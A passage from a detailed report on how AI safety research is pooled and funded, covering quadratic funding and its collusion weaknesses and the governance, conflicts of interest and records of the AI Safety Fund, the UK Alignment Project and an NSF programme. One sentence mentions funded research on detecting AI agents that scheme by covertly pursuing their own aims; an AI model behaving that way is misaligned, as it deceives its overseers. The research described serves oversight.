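A funder can also sometimes gain under this rule by misreporting its preferences. Suppose the philanthropy values a pound spent on tools at 90% of a pound spent on theory. If it says so, theory gets about £4.3 million. If it pretends that tools are unacceptable, theory gets £8 million and tools get £4 million, which the philanthropy prefers. It gains by concealing its support for a project that the agency will pay for anyway, much as Ben did. Brandl and colleagues cite a proof by Hylland that participants can sometimes gain by misreporting under every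 efficient rule, unless the rule makes one of them a dictator.

Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to an organisation of their choice, and in 2017 more than 10 million directed over €300 million. Each taxpayer names only one organisation, so two people who name different ones can't discover that both would be happy with a third. Brandl and colleagues suggest letting taxpayers list several and applying the Nash product rule. They also note that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had asked academics for ways to coordinate different foundations' giving. They propose the rule for such uses but do not describe a fund that already uses it.

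The model assumes that contributors have already decided to give, so it improves how their money is divided but does not solve free-riding. It also treats every pound spent on a project as equally valuable. In the example, the eighth million for testing tools counts as much as the first, although the engineers may have run out of useful things to build. The S-process handles this better because its curves can slope down, which gives later pounds less value than earlier ones.

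### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding does try to cure free-riding, with money from a sponsor. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, consider a sponsor who wants to pay for public goods but doesn't know which ones people need. Individuals give to the projects they value, and the sponsor tops up the gifts. If a project receives gifts of c₁, c₂ and so on, its total funding is

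F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A project with one gift of £900 gets no top-up, while a project with nine gifts of £100 each gets (9 × 10)², or £8,100, of which the sponsor pays £7,200. The formula rewards broad support because free-riding does the most damage when many people benefit a little from the same project.

The square roots also give contributors the right incentive. A contributor who gives an extra pound raises F by √F/√cᵢ pounds, so it keeps giving until the value it places on one more pound of total funding falls to √cᵢ/√F. Across all contributors, these values sum to 1, because the square roots of the gifts sum to √F. The last pound of funding is therefore worth one pound to the group, which is the condition for the best total.

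If the three funders in the free-riding example use quadratic funding, the philanthropy (a = 6) gives £3 million, the agency (a = 4) about £1.33 million and the company (a = 2) about £0.33 million. The project then gets £12 million, the best total for the three jointly, instead of £6 million.

The remaining £7.33 million comes from the sponsor. Buterin and colleagues' model raises this money through taxes. A coalition of funders can't tax, so it would need another donor willing to pay more than half the bill and let others choose the projects. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines how much efficiency is lost when the sponsor's budget is limited. If the sponsor scales back the top-ups to fit its budget, each gift brings in less extra money, and funders again have an incentive to free-ride.

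Collusion is a more serious weakness. The donor who gave £900 could secretly pass £100 to each of nine friends to give to the same project. The project would then receive £8,100 instead of £900, with the sponsor paying the difference. Identity checks would catch fake accounts, but they would miss this scheme because the friends are real people.

Two laboratories can do something similar without hiding any money. Suppose each has £100 to give and wants to fund its own project. If each gives only to its own project, each project gets £100. If they agree to split their gifts evenly between the two projects, each project gets (√50 + √50)², or £200, though neither laboratory has spent more or changed its opinion of the other's work. Buterin and colleagues assume that the sponsor can tell participants apart, and they discuss variations of the formula that limit collusion.

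In an AI safety fund, it would be hard to tell collusion from agreement. Twenty employees of one AI company might all give to the same project because their employer asked them to, or because they all know the field and think the project is good. If the sponsor treats them as one contributor, it ignores some real support, but if it treats them as twenty, a large company can easily steer the sponsor's money.

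Lying about one's preferences is generally expensive, because contributors express them with their own money. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used quadratic funding and published a guide called *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding*. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), a study of results from a crowdfunding platform, cites the guide. Ordinary matching schemes are a cruder version of the same idea. Buterin and colleagues cite New York City, which matched small donations to political campaigns at six to one, up to $175. They argue that such ratios and limits are largely arbitrary, and that their formula replaces them with a principle.

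Quadratic funding is a poor fit for a pool of three or four large institutions. It works best with many small contributors who each know something about the projects, and even then a popular research question may not be an important one.

### Setting the agenda

All three rules assess each project separately. Buterin and colleagues assume that no project affects the value of another, the Nash product rule adds up values project by project, and recommenders in the S-process draw a separate curve for each applicant. But research projects often depend on one another. A method for making AI models honest and a good test for dishonesty may each be worth little without the other, so a recommender who considers each proposal alone could rate both low. Discussion might fix this if both proposals have arrived, but recommenders can't draw a curve for a test that nobody has proposed.

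Quadratic funding is the most open of the three to new ideas, since anyone can propose a project at any time, but somebody still has to notice a gap in the research and persuade a team to fill it. A programme manager can call a laboratory and ask it to run the missing test.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund sets much of its agenda before the algorithm runs. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* include a 2024 round, expected to distribute $4.1 million, solely for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed way of building safeguards into AI chips. For 2026 the fund estimated it would distribute between $20 million and $40 million. It created separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for each, and Tallinn gave applicants guidance on his own priorities. If there were several funders instead of one, they would have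 to negotiate those themes and budgets themselves before any recommender could draw a curve.

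## The AI Safety Fund: what its records show

The AI Safety Fund's contributors chose its main focus before applications opened. On 25 October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that the fund would mainly support new evaluations of AI models and new techniques for red-teaming, which means probing a system for harmful abilities and weaknesses. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) reproduces the announcement.

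The four companies probably chose this priority themselves. The Frontier Model Forum had only just hired its executive director and hired its second employee in March 2024, according to its tax return, which the website Siviq reproduces. The Meridian Institute, the fund's first administrator, had not yet issued a call. Four philanthropic contributors joined the companies: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (later documents name his philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn. The announcement does not specify how much influence they had over the priority. According to a footnote, Packard had not yet formally committed its money.

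The original design called for an advisory committee of independent experts, people with grantmaking experience, and "experts from AI companies" to help Meridian, the fund's administrator. So even in that design, staff of the contributing companies could advise on grants for testing those companies' models.

The agenda later widened. In an April 2024 update included in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, Meridian asked researchers to comment on the agenda and named three areas for future calls: identifying risks, assessing ways to deal with them, and putting safeguards in place. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* on biosecurity, issued later in 2024, invited work on removing dangerous knowledge from models as well as testing for it. Meridian therefore seems to have had some freedom to interpret the theme it had inherited.

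It also restricted grants to research on models that companies had already deployed, so no company had to open an unreleased system to outsiders. But the restriction ruled out testing a model before release, when a bad result could still delay the launch.

### One round by invitation, one by competition

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | The companies announce the fund and promise a call for proposals within a few months |
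| April 2024 | Meridian announces the first grants, to researchers the fund had approached |
| 18 November 2024 | Calls open on biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| 16 December 2024 | A call opens on AI agents and synthetic content |
| 20 and 31 January 2025 | The calls close |
| 12 May 2025 | Meridian announces that it is closing |
| June 2025 | The Forum starts managing the fund, by its own account |
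| November 2025 | The Forum awards the second round |
| 11 December 2025 | The Forum names the 11 grantees |

The first open call came almost 13 months after the launch. By then the fund had committed a large part of its money to teams it had picked without a competition. In its first round, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

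The second round gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, or about $473,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports over 100 proposals, so fewer than 11% succeeded. Meridian had hoped to fund more projects. In the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity, it set an initial target of eight to ten projects across biosecurity and cybersecurity alone, at $350,000 to $600,000 each, and said it might go higher if the proposals were good. The call on agents came a month later, yet the whole round produced only 11 grants.

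Applicants on biosecurity and cybersecurity had nine weeks to write their proposals. The results were announced publicly 325 days after their deadline and 314 days after the deadline for proposals on agents. Successful teams may have heard earlier, since the Forum made the awards in November, nine to ten months after the deadlines. Even that wait was nearly as long as the one-year maximum the fund set for projects.

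Such a delay is especially awkward for research on frontier models. The fund's calls link to the Forum's definition, under which a frontier model outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Suppose a team proposed in January 2025 to test the best model then available, received its grant in November and finished in November 2026. By then, the model would count as frontier only if it outperformed every model widely deployed by November 2025. The team could switch to a newer model, but its study would then differ somewhat from the one the reviewers approved.

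Meridian's closure explains only part of the delay. Biosecurity and cybersecurity applicants had already waited 112 days when Meridian announced that it was closing. Another 213 days passed before the Forum named the grantees. Some of that time must have gone to ordinary review and contracts, but neither organisation has published a breakdown.

### The change of administrator

The Meridian Institute (2025) attributed its closure to a financial crisis caused by a shrinking pipeline of work and a difficult funding environment for American nonprofits. It planned to lay off most of its staff and finish winding down by the end of September. The Forum dates the announcement to June, but Meridian's notice is dated 12 May. Meridian did not blame the fund or its contributors. It worked mainly on other subjects, such as climate and food systems, and when money for that work ran short, the fund lost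 its administrator. Contributors who use an outside administrator to keep a programme independent also take on that administrator's financial risks.

A notice on the AI Safety Fund's website gives two reasons for choosing the Forum: its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and the chance to steer grants towards new safety problems as they arise. The notice does not mention any other candidate.

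This argument has some merit. Specialists from the Forum's member companies take part in its working groups on biological risks, cybersecurity and the security of AI systems, so its staff may know which tests developers lack and may be better placed than an outside charity to get a finished test into use. The fund also needed a new manager quickly, and the Forum made the second round of awards within about five months of taking over.

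The fund's closeness to AI companies is arguably a conflict of interest. Part of its stated purpose is to enable independent evaluations of frontier models, but the companies that make those models now govern the Frontier Model Forum, which manages the fund. The Forum's annual report lists six board members, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them work in policy or public affairs. Amazon and Meta have board seats even though they do not appear on the Forum's list of the fund's supporters. None of the fund's four philanthropic contributors has a seat. A company that gave the fund no money may therefore have more formal influence over the Forum than a foundation that contributed.

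The fund also moved to an administrator with a different tax status. Meridian ran it through Meridian Prime, which Granted's *Meridian Prime Inc* lists as a 501(c)(3) organisation, the American tax category for charities. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), a category for trade associations and other groups that promote their members' shared business interests. Its tax return on Siviq describes it as funded by membership fees and reports $2 million in dues for the year to June 2024. Each voting member appoints one director.

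The same return lists four of the five voting directors as independent, although the member companies had appointed those four. This isn't false, because the tax form defines independence mainly by whether directors receive money from the organisation itself. An unpaid director employed by an AI company can therefore count as independent, so the label is not evidence of independence from AI companies.

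Under the Forum's conflict-of-interest policy, directors sign a statement every year and certain people disclose financial interests and family relationships. These disclosures could reveal that a director owns shares in a grantee. A more likely conflict is that a director's employer makes the model an applicant wants to test, and the return does not describe what happens in that case.

Applicants to the second round had reason to expect more distance between the fund and its funders. In all three calls, including the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, the fund assured them that it was independent of its funders and that critical views of those funders would not rule out a grant. After they had applied on that basis, the Forum made the awards. The handover may have made little difference to this round if Meridian's reviewers had already ranked the proposals by May. Otherwise, an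 organisation governed by several of the funders oversaw the selection. The Forum has said only that the grantees came through a rigorous review.

The grants include work by Apollo Research on detecting AI agents that scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue aims of their own. The results could embarrass any of the contributing companies, so the grant offers some reassurance that contributors don't block unwelcome research. But the Forum has not published the rejected proposals, which number about 90 or more, so outsiders can't tell whether a contributor's objections led to any of the rejections. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

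The change also affects the programme manager's incentives. Meridian was fairly close, at least on paper, to the intermediary that Bernheim and Whinston proposed. The Forum fits that role less well because the companies appoint its board and pay its dues, so a programme manager there has reason to care what they think of every grant.

### How much money, and from whom

The Forum usually describes the fund as worth more than $10 million, but its annual report puts it at $12 million. The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million. That leaves between $0.8 million and $2.8 million, before subtracting any administrative fees, which neither Meridian nor the Forum has disclosed.

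In the same annual report, the Forum's executive director writes that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million through its "partnership" with the fund. The report does not explain why this is more than the $9.2 million in grants. The larger figure might include administrative costs or grants the Forum made directly.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund's money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. At the average size of a second-round grant, the remainder would pay for one to five more grants. The fund originally aimed to expand the whole field, but a narrower focus is perhaps sensible for a small balance. The Forum has not announced a call for proposals, so it could again approach chosen researchers, as the fund did in 2024. As of August 2026, the Forum's page on the fund listed only two rounds, with no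 grants from 2026.

Neither the Forum nor Meridian has published what each contributor paid, but one payment appears in tax records. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page from a database for grant seekers, lists a $1 million grant from OpenAI's nonprofit to Meridian Prime for the AI Safety Fund, the largest single grant on its list. Kindora dates the payment to 2025, but it seems to come from the nonprofit's return for 2024. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* gives the nonprofit's total grants that year as $7.6 million, so the fund received about 13% of them. The nonprofit spent far more on its own grants that year, including about $4.9 million that Kindora labels as research grants for "superalignment", OpenAI's term for controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

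If OpenAI paid only $1 million and the other three companies each paid the same, the companies supplied between a third and two fifths of the fund and the philanthropies supplied most of it. That would make the philanthropies' absence from the Forum's board harder to defend. But this is a guess based on one payment. OpenAI's for-profit company may have given more, and the other companies may have given different amounts.

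Meridian Prime's filings narrow the range only a little. Its 2024 filing shows revenue of $13.1 million and an operating budget of $1.9 million, according to Impala, a website that summarises nonprofits' tax data. No contributor provided half or more of the revenue, so none can have paid the fund more than about $6.5 million in that period. One would expect this gap between revenue and spending if the contributors had paid in but most of the grants had not yet gone out. But Meridian Prime had other projects and other funders, including the Rockefeller Foundation, so its accounts do not show the size of the fund.

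The Forum's return for July 2023 to June 2024 shows no contributions received and no grants paid. Meridian announced the first round during that period, so the money evidently did not pass through the Forum. The Forum's annual report gives a few lines on its own finances, including revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, and has no separate accounts for the fund. The second round alone was considerably larger than that revenue.

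### What remains unpublished

The fund was fairly open about how it would judge proposals. Its calls list eight criteria, including feasibility, technical qualifications and plans for handling sensitive findings, but give no weights. They also link to a conflict-of-interest policy and a template grant agreement. Applicants had to be eligible under the policy and confirm that they could sign the agreement. The Forum's announcement of the grantees and its page on the fund mention neither document, so it is unclear whether the same terms apply now.

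Several basic facts about decisions are missing from both organisations' announcements:

- who reviewed the proposals, and who sat on the advisory committee
- whether the committee still exists under the Forum
- who gives final approval, and whether a contributor or a member of the Forum's board can veto a grant
- when a reviewer or board member has to step aside
- how much each second-round grantee received

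Withholding some of this information may be justified. Reviewers often work anonymously so they can be frank, and a team studying biological weapons may not want its methods or budget discussed in public. Neither reason applies to the rules on vetoes and recusal, which the Forum could publish without naming anyone.

Tax records should eventually fill some of the gaps, though the forms don't require filers to state who can veto a grant. The Forum's return for July 2025 to June 2026 will be the first to cover the second round, and should list the larger grants to American organisations if the money passed through the Forum's accounts. The Forum signed its first return seven and a half months after the end of the financial year, so on the same schedule it would sign this one in February 2027. The Packard and McGovern foundations' own returns must also list the grants they pay, which could reveal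 how much each contributed to the fund.

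## The Alignment Project: what its records show

The Alignment Project is hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whereas the AI Safety Fund's host is governed by AI companies. The institute launched the project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million and nine partners. Six more organisations joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million. That is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, or roughly three times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

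In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the Institute invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to join later by contributing research grants, computing credits or venture capital for start-ups. The £27 million may therefore combine these quite different kinds of support.

### Who gave what

The table combines information from the launch announcement, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and Transformer's news report *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, which lists Anthropic as a second source of computing resources.

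| Contributor | Joined | Form of support | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2025 | Grants and staff time | None |
| UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), both public research funders | July 2025 | Not specified | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | July 2025 | Not specified | None |
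| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Cloud-computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing resources | None |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | Not specified | None |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Grant | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | "Funding" | None |
| Australian AI Safety Institute, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures | February 2026 | Not specified | None |
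| Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | Help with administering OpenAI's grant | None |

Only two of the sixteen organisations have a figure beside their names, so outsiders can't work out how much of the £27 million is cash. The main difficulty is knowing whether Amazon's computing credits are included. The launch announcement gave a total of over £15 million and listed grants, credits and venture capital as the support on offer, which suggests that the total covered all three. If so, up to a third of the original fund was computing time. But the UK AI Security Institute told applicants that it had £15 million to distribute among successful proposals and described the computing budget separately, which suggests that the credits were additional.

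If the total includes the full £5 million of credits, at most £22 million is cash or venture capital. If it excludes the credits, cash and venture capital could come to nearly £27 million, minus whatever Anthropic and others gave in kind.

The total also includes venture capital, which isn't equivalent to grant money because investors hope to get it back with a profit. The Institute told for-profit applicants that they might receive an investment in exchange for a share of their company. The government has not disclosed how much of the total is venture capital or which contributors provide it, though Sympatico Ventures and the Safe AI Fund are the most likely providers.

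The public share is just as unclear. Five of the contributors are government bodies from three countries. Since OpenAI's £5.6 million is private, public money can't exceed £21.4 million, or 79% of the £27 million. The share is almost certainly lower, because Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the other private contributors presumably also gave money.

Officials have also described the total in different ways. The February announcement put the funding available at "over £27 million". Two weeks later, the AI minister told parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the project was a consortium distributing "up to £27m". By August 2026, the project's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, reported that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. The differences may just be loose wording, but the first figure is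 a minimum, the second a maximum, and the third a sum already awarded.

### Who set the agenda

The UK AI Security Institute wrote the research agenda and published it when the fund opened. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the Institute's staff deliberately chose areas they thought AI safety researchers underrated. Their two goals were alignment in the narrow sense (designing AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions) and AI control (preventing harm even from a system that does attempt them).

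The Institute listed questions under these goals for each academic discipline, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, hoping to attract people who had never worked on AI safety. It described some areas in far more detail than others. Much of the alignment material concerned scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors), particularly debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The Institute attributed the difference to the past work of its teams and collaborators, and asked readers not to treat the level of detail as a ranking.

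Applicants may have treated it as one anyway. A mathematician new to the field will find it easier to write a proposal on a problem already broken into parts than on one described in only two sentences. The host's research interests could therefore have shaped the applications without anyone favouring those interests in the scoring.

In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute also welcomed proposals on other problems that served the two goals, and suggested looking for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. Anthropic was already a contributor by then, so one funder's published priorities had a small place in the call. This is much less influence than the four companies had over the AI Safety Fund's main theme.

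OpenAI, Microsoft and the other February contributors had even less opportunity to shape the first round's agenda. The research questions were already public, and applications had closed on 10 September 2025, five months before the government announced that these contributors had joined. They could have discussed the project with the Institute earlier.

The founding partners' influence on the agenda is harder to assess. Some had clear preferences. At the launch, for example, a representative of ARIA hoped for joint work on mathematically rigorous assurances for AI, to complement ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. According to Transformer, that programme is worth £59 million, more than twice the size of the coalition's entire fund. The Institute's agenda gives theory a prominent place, but its researchers already worked on theoretical questions, so the overlap doesn't show that ARIA asked for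 this emphasis.

### The advisers and their ties

On the project's website, the UK AI Security Institute says its expert advisers' job is to guide "the direction and research focus" of the fund. The government went further in its February announcement, describing the advisory board as leading the project. Neither account states whether the board votes, how often it meets or whether the Institute has ever changed a decision because of the board's advice.

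There are seven advisers:

- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and founder of LawZero, a nonprofit AI laboratory
- Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on OpenAI's board
- Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the University of California, Berkeley
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research
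- Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind
- Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University

Kolter's tie to OpenAI matters most because the fund takes company money. Both government announcements list his university post but omit his seat on OpenAI's board, which Transformer mentioned on the project's first day. He became an adviser about seven months before OpenAI contributed, so the contribution did not get him the role. But after it, one of OpenAI's directors was advising a fund that the company helped finance. The Institute could reasonably keep him, since few people know the subject as well, but it should then disclose his board seat and explain which discussions he leaves.

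Levine's employer is not a contributor, but it builds the kind of models that grantees may study. Shlegeris has a different kind of interest. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) is the part of the agenda on control, and one of its five listed authors is "Buck", evidently Shlegeris. He therefore helped define what the fund wanted in the area where his organisation specialises.

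Bengio's organization, LawZero, is one of the 60 grant recipients, and its project is the first of three examples the UK AI Security Institute chose to show the portfolio's range. Bengio is one of the most cited scientists in the field, and LawZero might well have won a grant on merit under any procedure. The advisory board also has no formal role in choosing grants under the published selection process. But in its announcement, the Institute names Bengio as LawZero's founder without mentioning that he advises the fund or describing any steps it took to keep the two roles separate.

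In their statements on the website, Goldwasser and Lincoln both endorse approaches that seek provable guarantees of alignment, and Lincoln explicitly supports the Institute's efforts to produce such guarantees. The Institute seems to have recruited at least some advisers who already agreed with its direction. That helps a programme stay coherent but makes the board a weaker check on the Institute's judgement.

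### Rules on conflicts of interest

The published rules on conflicts of interest give little detail. The UK AI Security Institute promised applicants that it would consider conflicts from the first review onwards, but it did not define a conflict or describe what a reviewer with one must do. The most specific safeguard applies to the Institute's own staff. The researcher who helps a team improve its proposal cannot sit on the panel that judges it or tell the team the result.

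The "Conflicts of Interest" section of a sample DSIT grant agreement covers grant recipients, not contributors, advisers or reviewers. Recipients must avoid activities that conflict with their obligations under the grant, and must have procedures for managing actual or perceived bias. The civil service has general rules for its own staff, but these may not settle what a company director on an unpaid advisory board should do.

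The government has other dealings with the contributing companies. The Institute tests their models and has found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release, according to a minister's answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a website's copy of the parliamentary record. The government has signed memoranda of understanding with both companies. In another answer in *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said Anthropic was building an AI assistant for the government's website and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice.

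These relationships could discourage the Institute from funding research that would annoy the companies, because it needs their cooperation to test models before release. But its testers routinely find faults in those models, and the companies have kept cooperating. A critical academic paper is unlikely to upset them more than the testing does. The published documents contain no evidence either way.

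The House of Commons science committee has raised concerns about a similar overlap elsewhere in the coalition. It wrote to the government about Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, who had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his post at ARIA. The committee objected because ARIA invests public money in research, much of it related to AI. ARIA and Anthropic are both founding partners of the Alignment Project, but the complaint was about ARIA's own spending, and there is no evidence that Clifford had any part in the project's grants.

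### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants had six weeks to write a short expression of interest. The form allowed 500 words for the problem and the proposed solution, 500 for the outputs and timetable, and 200 for the budget. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, applicants could ask for between £50,000 and £1 million, with larger sums at the funders' discretion, and the fund would pay all eligible costs.

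The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The selection steps below come from the institute's account of the results and its earlier guidance to applicants.

1. Staff checked that each applicant was eligible and carried out financial and legal checks.
2. Institute researchers, called Research Sponsors, assessed each expression of interest for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass on all five.
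3. The Institute shortlisted 101 proposals and assigned each one a Research Sponsor. Over three or four weeks, the sponsor helped the team to refine its methods, its budget and its account of how the research would make AI safer.
4. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Individual funders could also score them by their own criteria.
5. A selection board made the final decisions, and 60 projects received grants.

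At most 7.5% of applicants succeeded, compared with just under 11% in the AI Safety Fund's second round. The rate among shortlisted teams was 59%. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the mean award was £450,000. If £5 million of that was computing credits, each project received a mean of about £367,000 in other support. The Institute did not publish individual amounts in its announcement, so the typical grant could be well below either mean.

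At least 699 of the 740 or more rejections, about 94%, came at the expression-of-interest stage, before the independent panel saw any applications. The project's reputation for independent expert review therefore rests on a stage that rejected only 41 proposals. Institute researchers decided the first stage from about 1,200 words per applicant. The timetable gave them one week, or 160 applications per working day for a total of 800. The Institute may have taken longer than planned, and it had no earlier round from which to predict demand.

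Having the host's researchers make this cut has some advantages. They know the field, they apply one standard, and no outside contributor can veto a bold idea before the applicants have developed it. But a proposal that the Institute's specialists don't appreciate has little chance of reaching someone who might. Applicants rejected at this stage also received no individual feedback.

The contributors' separate scores are the feature most relevant to the theory of vetoes. According to the UK AI Security Institute, these scores are used only at the full-application stage. A low score from one funder need not stop a project if another is willing to fund it. For example, a company that dislikes a study of its own models might refuse to fund it, but DSIT could still do so. In that case, the separate scores would protect controversial work. The Institute has not published what happened when funders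 disagreed, or how many used their right to score.

None of the five criteria is about whether the research would happen without the grant. In contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the Institute's smaller Challenge Fund as being for research that would not otherwise occur. Alignment Project applicants could have other funding for the same project as long as they declared it.

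The government announced the results on 20 February 2026, 163 days after applications closed. That is about half the time the AI Safety Fund took in its second round, although the Alignment Project received roughly eight times as many proposals. The announcement came three months after the date promised in the guidance, though successful teams may have heard privately before then. The winners came from 8 of the 42 countries represented among the applicants. Without a breakdown of applications by country, it is impossible to tell whether the process favoured particular countries or reflected where most applicants worked.

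### What the contract lets the government do

The host's influence continues after selection. DSIT's sample agreement applies only to projects that DSIT funds, and other contributors may use their own contracts. Under the DSIT terms, the government reviews each grant every month and pays in arrears. After a review, it can raise or cut the grant or redefine the measures of success. It can also change the scope of the work with reasonable written notice, but recipients need agreement to make any change to the work. Either side can end the contract with 30 working days' notice.

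These terms are awkward for basic research, although much of the drafting looks standard for government and DSIT may rarely use its powers. A laboratory that hires a postdoctoral researcher for a year has only about six weeks of guaranteed funding, and DSIT accepts no liability for the cost of letting that person go. A theorist whose first idea fails in the third month has to explain the failure to a funder with a monthly list of milestones.

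Recipients own their results but must give the government a free licence to publish or even sell them. Under the agreement, recipients can spend grant money on publishing their research. They need permission before accepting matching money from anyone else, so DSIT could refuse a top-up from a company whose involvement it thought unsuitable. The signed contracts may differ in places, since the published sample still contains a marginal note in which an official asks whether a clause on breaches needs changing.

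Who pays also affects how long a project can last. The UK AI Security Institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. An 18-month project would therefore have been better suited to funding from another contributor.

### OpenAI's £5.6 million

OpenAI's contribution is the best case for studying how the coalition handles large sums from companies, because its size and some of its terms are public. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21% of the £27 million total and 47% of the £12 million added in February. The other £6.4 million added that month came from Microsoft and unspecified partners.

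When it announced the grant, OpenAI said that its money did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process". The order of events supports much of this. The Institute had chosen the questions, received the applications and put many proposals through expert review before OpenAI announced its contribution. Joining in July would have given OpenAI more opportunity to steer the research.

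But the existing process already includes the funders' separate scores. OpenAI could have submitted scores, or picked which approved projects its £5.6 million would pay for, and still have accurately described the process as unchanged. The grant agreement would show whether it did either, but neither OpenAI nor the Institute has published it. The Institute also hasn't published a list matching funders to projects, and such a list might not exist if OpenAI's money went into a common account.

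OpenAI says Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs and runs programmes for donors, is "supporting the grant's administration". This could mean anything from transferring the money to signing contracts with researchers and checking their reports. Its role matters because DSIT's terms bind only the projects that DSIT funds. If Renaissance issues the contracts for OpenAI's share, those researchers may have different rules on publication, intellectual property and termination. If it only passes the money to the government, they would presumably sign the same agreement as everyone else. OpenAI's announcement does not mention a fee for this work, and the government lists Renaissance among the coalition's supporters without specifying whether it also contributed its own money.

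Any influence OpenAI gained is probably over the Institute's next agenda, because the Institute would presumably like another £5.6 million. A multi-year commitment would have weakened the incentive to please the company, but OpenAI announced a single grant for the current round.

### The missing second round

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants, it told researchers that applications for another round would open that summer, and the UK government made the same promise. In March 2026 the Institute still expected to reopen applications in the summer. Its general grants page listed no new Alignment Project round in May, but the page was still advertising a webinar from June 2025, so the omission is only weak evidence that the plan had changed.

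By August the plan had changed, and the UK AI Security Institute announced on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expected to run other academic grant programmes and directed researchers to its grants page for updates.

The notice gives no reason. The same page reports that the first round awarded over £27 million, the entire published fund, so a second round would have needed new money. The February announcements promised another round but named no funder for it. The contributors may have declined to pay again, but the Institute might equally have lacked staff to run a second competition or preferred a different kind of programme. No public statement favours one explanation over another.

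The change matters most to the teams that came close to getting funded. The Institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and reapply in a later round. Its researchers had already spent weeks improving the proposals of 41 shortlisted teams. Other funders could perhaps use that work, as donors can use the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list of further opportunities, but the Institute has not published the proposals or their scores. It may have shared them privately with coalition members.

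Teams that won grants may also face a funding gap. Recommended project lengths start at four months, so some projects could finish before the Institute announces any successor programme.

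## Joint calls and private money routed through public research agencies

The UK AI Security Institute had to create a selection process for the Alignment Project. Donors can avoid that work by giving money to an agency that already funds university research. In 2023 Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation it advised, gave money to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at American colleges and universities.

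### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The programme they paid for, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, covered any system that used machine learning, from self-driving cars to chatbots. It aimed to let designers back their safety claims with proofs or rigorous tests. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years on about nine projects a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

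Open Philanthropy lists a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If that was all the private money, the donors planned to pay a quarter of the cost and taxpayers the rest. NSF received the donors' money and made the grants itself, so the programme was a pooled fund hosted by a public agency.

NSF issued the call but hasn't published who drafted it. The call describes the programme as building on the "joint goals" of NSF and the two donors, and parts of it sound like alignment research. It lists systems that competently pursue unintended objectives among the failures to prevent, and invites work on reverse-engineering what a trained model has learned. The wording was broad enough to suit both Open Philanthropy and NSF. Open Philanthropy filed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, while NSF's Michael Littman told Federal News Network that the programme was about building safe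 software, using principles borrowed from bridges and airplanes.

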